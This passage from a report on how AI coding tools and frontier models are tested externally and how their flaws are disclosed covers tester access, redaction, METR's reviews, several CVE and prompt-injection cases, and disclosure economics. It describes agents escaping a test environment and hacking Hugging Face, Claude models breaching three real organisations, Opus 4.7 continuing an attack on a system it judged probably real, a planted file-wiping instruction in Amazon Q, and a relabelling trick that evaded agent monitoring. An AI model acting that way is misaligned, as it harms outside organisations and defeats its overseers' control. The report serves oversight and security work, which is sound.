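The institute found no mention of external testing for Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, which leaves open whether anyone tested them.

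A reader who knows the tester's name can look up its record and its ties to the developer, and can ask whether the developer's summary is fair. Google DeepMind and xAI did not name their testers. xAI's terms look generous, with the longest access in the table, but the only evidence for these terms is the company's own survey answer.

The developer also decides whether a test happens. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) argues that if reviews are left to developers' discretion, companies may commission them mainly when they expect good results. Flaws in unreviewed products then stay out of the record, and the published reviews make the market look better than it is.

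Google DeepMind pays its outside testers for their time, and Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and Codex. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, refuses payment for its assessments but accepts free use of the developer's models. A tester may soften a finding to get the next contract or, if unpaid, to get access to the next model. Charnock and colleagues suggest that testers disclose their ties, accept no payment that depends on the result, and wait before taking a job at a company they have assessed. They advise against excluding everyone with a past connection to an AI company, because too few people have the necessary skills.

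### Access, information and time

Testers can work only with the access the developer gives them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers send prompts and read the answers, sometimes together with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal calculations, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and lets testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives testers full access to the model's internals.

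Black-box testers can try only a tiny fraction of possible prompts, so they can miss a dangerous behaviour that appears under unusual conditions. Deeper access makes it less likely that they will miss one, but it also gives a careless or dishonest tester more to leak. For instance, an expert can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities alone. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own servers or bringing the testers into their offices.

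Outside testers of a coding tool need information about its scaffold at least as much as they need access to the model. In the taxonomy, even the lowest level of disclosure about a model's deployment includes its standing instructions, tools and permissions. The highest level adds how the scaffold builds prompts, runs its loop and filters outside content. Without this information, a tester who plants an instruction in a bug report and sees no effect may not be able to tell whether the model ignored it or a filter removed it first. If a filter removed it, a programmer who switches the filter off could be at risk.

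Testers may also want to compare their results with the developer's own. OpenAI once told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This was of some use, but METR could not check the claim without seeing those results.

Testers also have reason to protect their prompts, because a developer that stores them could train its next model to pass the same test. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute or stated publicly that they don't retain the content of such tests, although Google DeepMind's testers share some prompts by agreement. OpenAI offers not to retain the content if testers request this and it is technically feasible.

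Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which model developers can sign, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that the outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week. In a week, testers can run the attacks they already have, but they usually can't design new ones for the product, repair a test that failed for technical reasons, or repeat runs often enough to measure a low failure rate.

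A longer test also has a drawback, because the developer may keep changing the product while the testers work. After four weeks, the testers may have a thorough report on a version that nobody will use. This is especially likely with coding tools that are updated often, which is a reason to retest the release version.

The timing of a test also affects who can benefit from it. OpenAI's outside testers finished their work on GPT-5 after the company had deployed the model widely among its own staff. Their results could still protect customers, but came too late to inform the decision about internal use. xAI and Z.ai say their external tests came first.

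### Results with and without safeguards

A developer can give testers the product with its safeguards on, with some of them off, or both. Reporting only the results with safeguards on makes the product look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. Charnock and colleagues credit this point to a 2025 paper by Bowen and colleagues of FAR.AI, a research non-profit.

A report that covers only tests run with a tool's filter on can hide large differences between the underlying models. In an invented example, planted instructions fool tool A's model in 2% of attempts, and a filter stops half of those attacks. They fool tool B's model in 50% of attempts, and its filter stops 98% of those. With the filters on, 1% of attempts succeed against either tool, so the two would look equally safe in the report. If attackers learn to get past the filters, the rate rises to 2% for tool A and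 50% for tool B.

A report that covered only the unprotected versions would mislead in the other direction. Tool B would look 25 times as dangerous as tool A, although customers who leave the filters on currently face the same failure rate with either. Customers need the rate with filters to judge today's product, and the rate without them to judge how much its safety depends on that single layer of protection.

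For GPT-5, OpenAI gave outside testers access to a version with the usual filters, a version with the filters off, and a version that also lacked refusal training. A tester with all three can work out how much the filters and the refusal training each contribute. Trajectory Labs did something similar for a coding tool by testing Codex with and without its Auto-review mode.

### Who edits the findings

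The table's last column leaves out some important differences. OpenAI's testers can publish without approval if they independently test the released model. Work done before release falls under a confidentiality agreement, and the testers need OpenAI's approval to publish it. OpenAI also writes its own summary for the system card. It asks the tester to confirm the facts but has the final say over what goes in. For GPT-5, METR also published a full report, so readers could compare the two accounts.

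Google DeepMind's testers chose their own methods and gave the company their analyses and raw data. The company's experts then rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. Readers see only the company's rating, even if a tester considered a flaw more serious. Readers can't ask the testers for their own assessments, because Google DeepMind didn't name them.

Under "company review and possible redaction", a reviewer might correct a wrong version number, remove instructions that would help an attacker, or cut an embarrassing result. Whether the report is still worth reading depends on which of these the agreement allows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed limits for evaluators who work inside a company. According to Charnock and colleagues, the developer could remove information that is sensitive for security, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential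 to a third party, but could not remove a finding simply because it was unfavourable.

The commercial category could still become a loophole, because almost any bad test result can hurt sales. Charnock and colleagues add a useful check by having the evaluator keep control of the text and state whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

### From silence to full findings

*Embedded Assessments* distinguishes four levels of publication. Suppose an outside tester had run the invented test described earlier, in which a coding agent leaked a dummy password in 14 of 1,000 runs. The level the tester and the developer agreed on would determine what a programmer could learn from the test.

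At the lowest level of disclosure, the tester reports only to the tool's developer, and programmers who use the tool don't learn that the test took place. The developer can fix the problem without alerting attackers or attracting lawsuits, and may allow deeper testing on these terms. But no customer can hold the company to account if it ignores the finding.

The next level is a statement that gives the tester's client, the purpose of the test and its dates. This confirms that an outsider tested the product, at almost no risk to the developer. But customers may read "independently tested for prompt injection in May" as a pass, even though the statement would still be true if the agent had leaked the password in every test.

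With a summary, the programmer also learns the main findings, the access the testers had, the limitations and the recommendations. A summary takes less work than a full report and reveals fewer details that an attacker could use. But the two sides may disagree about what belongs in it. A near miss is easy to leave out, even if it exposed a serious weakness.

Only a detailed report would give her the figure of 14 in 1,000, the methods and the evidence. Such a report takes longer to write and negotiate, and it contains more evidence for the developer to redact. Charnock and colleagues still recommend that evaluators embedded in a company produce detailed reports at least every quarter, and that the developer respond publicly to each key recommendation.

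A promise to publish a summary or a detailed report can include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings after seeing them. The purpose and dates of the engagement still become public. Supporters of the clause argue that a nervous company might otherwise refuse the test, and that a private finding can at least lead to a repair. However, letting developers block findings biases the public record.

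Suppose ten developers commission reviews, four reviews find a serious flaw, and the developers block publication of three of those four. Customers see seven reports, one of which describes a serious flaw, and might conclude that about 14% of the products have one, when the true share is 40%. The duty to disclose the dates helps because customers can see that three more reviews took place and ask why their findings weren't published.

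### METR's review at OpenAI

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, for an independent analysis. The analysis concerned agents in a security test rather than a coding tool on sale, but its terms are public in unusual detail.

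OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 July that METR and Redwood would publish the terms, scope and findings of their investigation. They did so on 26 August in a 91-page report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI published its own 37-page report the same day. METR and Redwood had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope.

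Three people did the work, two from METR and one from Redwood. OpenAI first planned for two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for six days in all.

**Data.** On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 transcripts of agent runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. It also provided 1.2 million entries from a system the agents had used to exchange messages. The team spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. It could ask for more data, but it could not query the main model involved or directly inspect OpenAI's infrastructure.

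**Payment.** METR took no money, but used free access to OpenAI's models that it valued at about $400,000.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and the agreement listed seven questions about what the agents did and why. In a blog post with the same title as the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) notes that related activity began in May and that the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July. Both were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

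OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, for the test in which the incident began. METR thinks the classifiers would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, but assessing this was also out of scope. The report therefore describes the agents' behaviour only without this important safeguard.

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of the engagement in general, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The private version of METR's report contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, citing intellectual property, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used.

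According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text notes it. This assurance is valuable because it comes from people who saw the unredacted version, but it doesn't cover questions the team was not allowed to examine.

The extra visits show how much a short engagement can miss. If the team had left after the two planned days, it would have based its report on about a fifth of the transcripts. The team had also assumed that a recurring word in the messages was the name of a project phase, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent.

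There were over a thousand very long transcripts, too many for three people to read even in six days, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the incident. METR reports that these agents made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were analysing. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have noticed a lie.

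METR also says it knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident, and that this affected its judgement during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its conclusions.

One commenter on the report's page on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argued that no other industry would call such a report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The commenter wanted powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first set of data proved inadequate.

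The criticism of the terms is fair, especially on scope, because a company that chooses which questions the testers examine can avoid a bad answer without redacting anything. But the critics knew about the limits largely because METR had published them. Someone who read only OpenAI's report would have had no outside account to compare it with.

### Evaluators inside the company

The review at OpenAI was an embedded assessment, in which outside evaluators get access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe one earlier case, in which a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

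This assessment found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic hadn't known about, one of which involved a coding tool. Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, and changing a single setting gave the activity a different label, so it escaped monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, and a tester with an ordinary Claude Code subscription would have had little chance of finding it. The result concerns Anthropic's supervision of its own agents and doesn't show how often Claude Code fails for customers.

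METR published the findings in a broader report on four companies, none of which had a right to approve the text. But METR noted that some supporting context had been removed and that not every omission was marked. Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings, but Charnock and colleagues found no description of a formal process that would have applied if it had refused to act.

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions like those of its internal risk teams. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed only general support. The same month, Charnock and colleagues listed only METR's two engagements as completed embedded assessments and urged developers to begin hosting evaluators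 immediately.

Stationing evaluators at a company permanently would solve several problems of short visits. They would already know the systems when an incident occurred and could check whether a repair still worked after the next update. There are precedents in other industries. The US nuclear regulator, for example, stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. But long contact can make inspectors too friendly with the people they inspect, so Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review the findings from time to time.

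The pledges will inform the public only if they give evaluators the right to publish their findings. An evaluator can work on site with full access to the logs and still be allowed to tell outsiders only the dates of the visit.

Customers of coding tools would also need a broader assessment than the one Charnock and colleagues propose as a start. Their proposal covers how a developer monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do, and whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic's employees use Claude Code, so some weaknesses found this way could also affect customers. But customers' settings may differ from those inside Anthropic, and the assessment would not cover other companies' scaffolds.

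## How flaws and incidents become public

Many of the public reports about failures in particular coding tools come from security firms and independent researchers, because the developer doesn't get to edit the findings when outsiders find a security flaw in a released tool on their own initiative. Most of them follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a custom older than AI coding tools, in which the finder reports the flaw privately and publishes after a fix or a deadline.

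### From private report to public record

Whoever finds a flaw reports it to the developer's security address or through a platform such as HackerOne, which handles flaw reports for many companies. Someone then triages the report by reproducing the reported behaviour, deciding whether it is a flaw and rating its severity. If the developer accepts the report, its engineers write a fix. The developer then publishes an advisory, a notice to customers that lists the affected versions and the one to install. The developer or another authorised organisation also gives the flaw a CVE number, which identifies it in a public catalogue that security teams use worldwide. Finally, the finder publishes a full account.

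Deadlines keep this process from continuing indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives companies 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally gives 45. These deadlines are customs, and a finder can agree to wait longer.

Once a disclosure deadline passes, the person who found a flaw can publish it even if the developer ignored the report. Invited testers lack this leverage, so the public may never hear of an unwelcome safety evaluation that the developer ignores. A developer that fixes a flaw also has a practical reason to announce it, because customers need to know which version is safe.

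GCVE's *CVE-2025-59944* (2025) describes a weakness in how Cursor protected sensitive files, which an attacker could exploit through prompt injection to run programs on the user's computer. The weakness affected versions up to 1.6.23, and version 1.7 fixed it, so a programmer can act on the entry immediately. But the entry doesn't give the share of attempts in which a planted instruction would succeed. CVE entries usually come with a severity score, which estimates how bad an attack would be and how hard it is to carry out, not how often it would succeed.

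Counting CVE entries doesn't help much in comparing the safety of tools. A tool with 20 entries may have had more people examining it than a tool with none, or its developer may publish flaws more readily.

The CVE catalogue also leaves out much of what can go wrong with a coding agent. If an agent writes the O'Brien security hole into the shop's code, any CVE entry would normally concern the shop's software, not the agent. If an agent agrees to write ransomware, there is no faulty line of code in the agent to correct. Most entries for coding tools therefore concern weak permissions and ways for attackers to bypass them.

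### Cursor and the report it left unanswered

On 15 December 2025, the security company Mindgard found that Cursor on Windows would run a malicious program hidden in a project as soon as someone opened the project. The dates up to 14 July in this table are from Mindgard's *Cursor 0day*.

| Date | Event | Who knew the details |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2025 | Mindgard emails Cursor's security address | Mindgard |
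| 15 January 2026 | Cursor's security chief replies, and Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne | Mindgard, HackerOne and probably Cursor |
| 16 January | The bounty programme closes the report as out of scope, then reopens it after HackerOne reproduces the flaw | The same |
| 20 January | HackerOne confirms that Cursor has the report | Mindgard, HackerOne, Cursor |
| 16 February to 1 April | Mindgard asks for news four times and gets no answer from Cursor | The same |
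| 1 June | Mindgard tells HackerOne that it plans to publish | The same |
| 14 July | Mindgard publishes | Everyone, including attackers |
| 17 July | The flaw appears in the CVE catalogue | Everyone |
| August | Cursor confirms a fix | Everyone |

Mindgard lost the first month because an automated step failed to invite it to Cursor's private bounty programme. It waited 211 days in all, more than twice Project Zero's deadline.

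Cursor was able to handle such reports quickly. SiliconANGLE's *Cyata flags agentic AI supply-chain risk in Cursor remote code execution bug* (2025) describes a different flaw that Cursor patched within two days. The Hacker News (2026) notes that Cursor published an advisory on another company's finding on 13 February, three days before one of Mindgard's unanswered requests.

In *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), Cursor said it had decided that the report was outside its bounty programme because customers choose which projects to open. It admitted that it had not told Mindgard this in good time. It called the risk limited because the flaw affected only Windows and required a malicious file with a particular name. It recommended a setting called Workspace Trust, which opens unfamiliar projects in a restricted mode.

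In *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*, Mindgard, which found the flaw, objects that Workspace Trust is off by default and that the restricted mode disables the AI features people use Cursor for. Mindgard adds that a company can refuse to pay for a report and still protect its customers. That point is hard to dispute, and Cursor did eventually change the software. Mindgard sells security testing and benefits from the publicity, but HackerOne had reproduced the flaw, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63093* (2026) rates its severity at 8.7 out of 10.

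Customers still couldn't easily find out whether they were safe. In *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry for the git.exe (CWE-426)*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a customer wrote that their security team had paused the use of Cursor. News reports quoted the company as saying it had addressed the flaw on 13 July, a day before Mindgard published, but Cursor's own statement at the time mentioned only Workspace Trust. Cursor later confirmed in the thread that it had changed the code, and promised to work on how it communicates such issues. If the July date is right, Mindgard apparently didn't know about the fix when it published.

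The flaw was added to the CVE catalogue without an advisory from Cursor. The references in MITRE's entry, *CVE-2026-63093*, are Mindgard's article, an advisory from the security company VulnCheck, and Cursor's home page.

### Amazon Q Developer and the attacker who told a reporter

In July 2025, an attacker altered Amazon Q Developer, an Amazon Web Services coding tool, and then told a journalist about it. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) relays the attacker's account. On 13 July, the attacker submitted a change to the tool's public code repository and obtained administrator credentials. On 17 July, Amazon released version 1.84.0, which included the attacker's change.

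A hacker planted an instruction in Amazon's AI coding agent directing it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. 404 Media broke the story in *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* and judged the actual risk to be low. The hacker claimed to want to expose Amazon's "security theater".

The newsletter Last Week in AWS complained that Amazon had removed the version from the marketplace without an advisory or even a changelog note. The first advisory came on the evening of 23 July. The Information reports that AWS would not explain on the record why it had waited.

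According to a copy of its original text, AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) first reported that someone had "attempted" a "potentially unapproved code modification", with no effect on end users. Two days later, AWS revised the bulletin to say that the malicious code had gone out to customers in version 1.84.0 and had failed to run only because of a syntax error. AWS also gave the cause, an access token with overly broad rights, and told customers to remove that version.

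Both texts say that customers suffered no damage, but someone who read only the first would probably have concluded that the malicious code never reached their computer. An accurate account was available eight days after the release. The CVE entry followed on 30 July, with a medium severity score of 5.1, according to RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* (2025).

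The attacker put malicious code into an Amazon tool that customers were installing, so this was not coordinated disclosure. The attack could have happened even if the underlying model had done well on a prompt injection test, because the attacker got in through the way Amazon built and released the tool.

AWS has since disclosed other flaws in its coding tools. Its *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (October 2025) responds to a researcher's blog posts about prompt injection problems. AWS published *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* on 23 June 2026, about two weeks before the finder of the second flaw went public, which is the order coordinated disclosure is meant to produce.

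### One weakness in six tools

*GhostApproval* describes a weakness that the security company Wiz found in six coding tools. A malicious project could get the agent to change a file elsewhere on the computer. In several tools, the approval prompt named only a harmless-looking file inside the project, so the programmer didn't know what she was approving. Wiz reported the problem to each tool's developer separately before publishing on 8 July 2026.

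| Developer or tool | First report, 2026 | Response | Outcome by 8 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augment | 12 February | Acknowledged after 12 days | No fix announced |
| Anthropic, Claude Code | 14 February | Rejected the next day as outside its threat model | Warning present in current versions |
| Google, Antigravity | 26 February | Acknowledged the same day | Fix on 22 May |
| Cursor | 27 February | Acknowledged on 2 March | Fix in version 3.0; CVE entry on 5 June |
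| Cognition, Windsurf | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June | No fix announced |
| AWS, Amazon Q Developer | 5 March | Acknowledged the next day | Fix on 27 May |

Google and AWS each took about 12 weeks to release a fix. Wiz dates both Cursor's fix and its CVE entry to 5 June. But Mindgard was already testing Cursor 3.2.16 on 30 April, so version 3.0 must have come out earlier, and Cursor's customers probably had the fix at least five weeks before they could read about the flaw.

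A threat model is a developer's description of the attacks it commits to defending against. Anthropic argued that the user had confirmed they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied that approval means little if the prompt hides which file will change.

On 7 July, Anthropic told Wiz that it had added a warning for such cases in version 2.1.32, released on 5 February, nine days before the report. This is hard to reconcile with Wiz's table, which lists the later version 2.1.42 for Claude Code, though the warning may not have covered the case Wiz tested. In February, Anthropic had answered that the problem was out of scope and did not say that it had already dealt with it.

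Anthropic gave a similar answer to another security company a few months later. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, reports that four terminal coding tools (Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI) could start programs chosen by a project's author as soon as the user agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic holds that trusting a folder means accepting its whole configuration. It had earlier fixed a related flaw that let such programs start before the user was asked, because that broke the boundary set by the trust prompt.

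Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may set the boundary there, but argues that users can't give informed consent when the question about trusting a folder doesn't mention that programs will start. Older versions of Claude Code included this warning and let users trust the folder without starting the programs.

Anthropic's boundary is defensible, because programmers have always taken a risk when they run a stranger's code, and no tool can remove that risk entirely. But Anthropic's own evidence suggests that consent is a weak safeguard. In the study it commissioned on approval prompts, people who could at least see the commands let through 86% of the clearly dangerous ones.

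Developers also differ on what counts as a vulnerability. One of the two flaws in AWS's June bulletin works only after the user has agreed to trust the project, but AWS still gave it a CVE number and fixed it. Another developer can treat a similar problem as intended behaviour, which is another reason not to rank tools by their number of CVE entries.

Adversa AI didn't report TrustFall privately to the makers of the other three tools. It checked those tools only after Anthropic had replied, and decided the problem was a convention shared across products, which no single company could fix. This is a weak reason for skipping the private reports, because each company could have changed its own prompt. Adversa AI itself reported that Gemini CLI already listed the programs about to start.

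### Bug bounties and prompt injection

A bug bounty pays people who report flaws within a published scope. Staufer and colleagues found a bounty or some other disclosure programme for 18 of the 30 agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. The count doesn't show which reports the developers will accept.

Prompt injection is often only partly in scope. Cursor generally excludes problems that depend on malicious material already in the programmer's project, including prompts and outside content. Read literally, this exclusion rules out the malicious bug report about O'Brien. The Cursor flaw fixed in version 1.7 also relied on prompt injection, but it was a conventional vulnerability because Cursor's protection of sensitive files had a gap that engineers could close whatever the model did.

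Google's bounty for AI products, which began in October 2025, covers planted instructions that cause harmful actions or leak private data, but not jailbreaks that only produce forbidden text. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, accepts prompt injections that take over a user's agent, but only if they work at least half the time. Anthropic's responses to Wiz and Adversa AI show that it may reject an attack that depends on a folder the user has agreed to trust, even if the attack works every time.

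OpenAI's condition reflects the difficulty of reproducing attacks on a model. Cursor's Windows flaw was easy to confirm because the software did the same thing each time, but a model may follow a planted instruction in one run and ignore it in the next. If an attack works 5% of the time, someone who tries it ten times has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of never seeing it work and closing the report. An attack that works half the time almost never fails ten times in a row, so the threshold makes reports quicker to triage.

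It also leaves out attacks that matter. If an attack works 5% of the time and a criminal plants it in 1,000 projects, each opened once by a vulnerable agent, the criminal can expect about 50 successes.

Checking a fix is just as difficult, because a few failed attempts can't show that the attack no longer works. If retraining the model only lowers the attack's success rate from 5% to 1%, the flaw is reduced but not gone, and there is no good way to record this in an advisory that lists versions as affected or fixed.

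### Safe harbour and shared flaw reports

People who test AI systems without an invitation could lose their accounts or be sued, even when they mean well. Terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, and a company's misuse filters may treat a researcher's attacks like a criminal's.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes as a remedy that developers promise not to sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. Developers would also promise to protect those researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting trusted universities or non-profits vouch for them and by offering a fair appeal against suspensions. The second promise needs some form of vetting because criminals might claim to be researchers.

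Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) calls for standard reports of AI flaws, disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a safe harbour, and a coordination centre that would pass each report to every company it affects. "Flaw" here includes harmful behaviour that a traditional security programme might reject.

A coordination centre would have been useful for both GhostApproval and TrustFall. Wiz had to report GhostApproval to six companies through separate channels, and waited 113 days for Windsurf's maker to acknowledge it. With TrustFall, a centre could have warned the three companies that got no separate report. But sharing an unfixed flaw widely makes leaks more likely, and a centre without legal powers couldn't force anyone to fix it.

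Safe harbour would have changed less in these cases. Mindgard, Wiz and Adversa AI don't describe legal threats or banned accounts in their reports. They complain about vendors not responding, what is in scope and what counts as a flaw. But these security companies can presumably afford lawyers. A student who decides that testing is too risky has nothing to publish, so the published cases probably understate the need for legal protection.

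Companies have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI's bounty for safety problems covers more than a traditional security bounty. In January 2026 HackerOne introduced a standard safe harbour statement for AI research, which protects researchers only if the company whose product they test has adopted it. The count of 18 agents with a bounty or disclosure programme doesn't show how many offer such protection.

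### When companies report their own incidents

Some failures can become public only if the company looks for them in its own records. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped and broken into Hugging Face, the incident that METR later reviewed. Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests measured models' hacking skills and did not test Claude Code.

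Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review, which began two days later. According to Hamit (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July, found all three incidents by the next day and notified the affected organisations on 27 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the organisations had noticed nothing, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third, so an outsider would have had little chance of reporting these cases.

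The models had instructions to break into simulated systems and find a hidden piece of data. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) explains that the prompts said they had no internet access, but a configuration error in the systems of the outside testing company Irregular had left a connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew the connection was open. Irregular is also the outside tester named in the AI Agent Index's entry for Codex.

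Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had false information about their surroundings. This explanation fits the internal research model, which stopped when it concluded that its target was real. It fits Opus 4.7 less well, because that model continued its attack after determining that it was probably in a real environment. Anthropic reported this detail itself, although it weakens the company's interpretation.

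The report also gives the total number of runs, which CVE entries lack. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access and found the problem in six, or about one in 23,500. The models had been told to hack something, so this isn't the rate at which Claude breaks into companies in ordinary use. The figure is also accurate only if Anthropic's search caught every case.

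Until late July, the public could not tell a company that had no such incidents from one that hadn't looked for them. Anthropic itself hadn't looked until then. It urged other AI developers to carry out similar reviews, but unless the law requires a company to report, it decides whether to search its records and whether to publish what it finds.

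## Why developers withhold results

A developer whose tool does well in a safety evaluation could use the result to win customers, so it is odd that developers publish so few results. A well-known argument in economics implies that they would publish nearly all of them. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument in 1981, and it applies to sellers who know the quality of their product better than buyers do.

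Suppose coding tools have safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it for free but can't lie about it, and buyers pay more for a tool they expect to be safer. If nobody publishes, buyers expect the average score of 50 from every tool, so developers above 50 gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the remaining tools score between 0 and 50 and expect 25 from them, so developers above 25 gain by publishing too. The score buyers expect from tools without published scores falls to 12.5, then to 6.25. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the worst developer has nothing to gain by publishing.

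The 2025 AI Agent Index found no published internal safety results for 25 of its 30 agents. The argument that market pressure will lead developers to publish works only if publishing is free, every developer has a result, and buyers treat silence as a bad sign, though any of these assumptions can fail.

### When publishing has a cost

Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) adds the assumption that publishing hurts a firm, for example by giving competitors useful information. If that harm is equivalent to 20 points, a developer that publishes a score of 70 ends up no better off than if it had published nothing and buyers had assumed a score of 50.

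Let t be the score at which a developer does equally well either way. Developers below t stay silent, and buyers expect t/2 from them. A developer at exactly t gets t − 20 by publishing and t/2 by staying silent, so

t − 20 = t/2, which gives t = 40.

If publishing costs a developer the equivalent of 20 points and buyers rate silent developers at 20, a developer with a score of 50 publishes, because it is left with 30. A developer with a score of 30 would be left with 10, so it stays silent. The cutoff is twice the cost, or 40 points, and the 40% of the market below it publishes nothing, although every developer has a result and buyers judge the silent ones correctly on average. At a cost of 50 points or more, nobody publishes.

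### When some developers have no test

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) describes a market in which publishing is free, but some sellers have nothing to publish and can't prove that they have nothing. Suppose 30 of 120 developers have run no test, and the other 90 know their scores. The tools in the two groups are equally good on average, and each group would average 50 if all its tools were tested.

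Buyers see only who is silent. The silent group consists of the 30 untested developers and those of the 90 who scored below some cutoff t. There are 0.9t of these low scorers, with an average of t/2. A developer at the cutoff gains nothing from publishing, so its score must equal the average of the silent group:

(30 × 50 + 0.9t × t/2) / (30 + 0.9t) = t

Multiplying out gives 0.45t² + 30t − 1,500 = 0, and the positive solution is t = 33.3. A third of the 90 tested developers, or 30, score below that, with an average of 16.7. They and the 30 untested developers, who average 50, publish nothing. These 60 developers average 33.3 and make up half the market, although only a quarter of the market has no results to publish.

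Developers with low scores can stay silent because buyers can't distinguish them from developers that never ran a test. If every developer had to state truthfully whether it had run a test, buyers could separate the two groups. Grossman and Milgrom's argument would then apply to the low scorers too, and they would disclose their results to avoid being taken for even lower scorers.

If scores are evenly spread, the silent share in Dye's model is the square root of the untested share, so if only 1% of developers have no test, 10% stay silent. The 25 silent agents out of 30 (83%) would imply an untested share of about 69% in Dye's model. In Verrecchia's model, the same silence would occur with every agent tested and a publishing cost of about 42 points. Neither figure is an estimate of the real market, but they show that a count of silent developers reveals little about why they are silent.

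### How buyers read silence

Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested the third assumption in a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). One player saw a number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or say nothing. The other player then guessed the number. The guesser earned more for an accurate guess, while the first player earned more when the guess was high. In theory, only a player with a 1 should stay silent.

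The informed players revealed high numbers and withheld many low ones. Many guessers weren't sceptical enough when a number was withheld, so withholding low numbers benefited the informed players, who predicted the guesses correctly on average. Guessers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned the true number after guessing.

Programmers rarely get that kind of feedback. Someone who chooses a tool with no published results may use it for a year without learning how often it follows planted instructions. The guessers also knew that the other player had a number and had chosen to hide it, whereas a buyer may never wonder whether a test result exists. For both reasons, real buyers are probably less sceptical than the people in the experiment.

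Alan Mathios (2000) found something similar in a real market, that for salad dressings in the United States. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them voluntarily and most high-fat ones did not. The fattiest dressings lost market share once the law required labels, which suggests that some customers had not inferred that unlabeled dressings were high in fat.

If buyers assume that a coding tool with no published safety results is average, every developer with a below-average score does better by withholding it, even if publishing is free and every developer has run a test.

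### Anthropic's redaction rules

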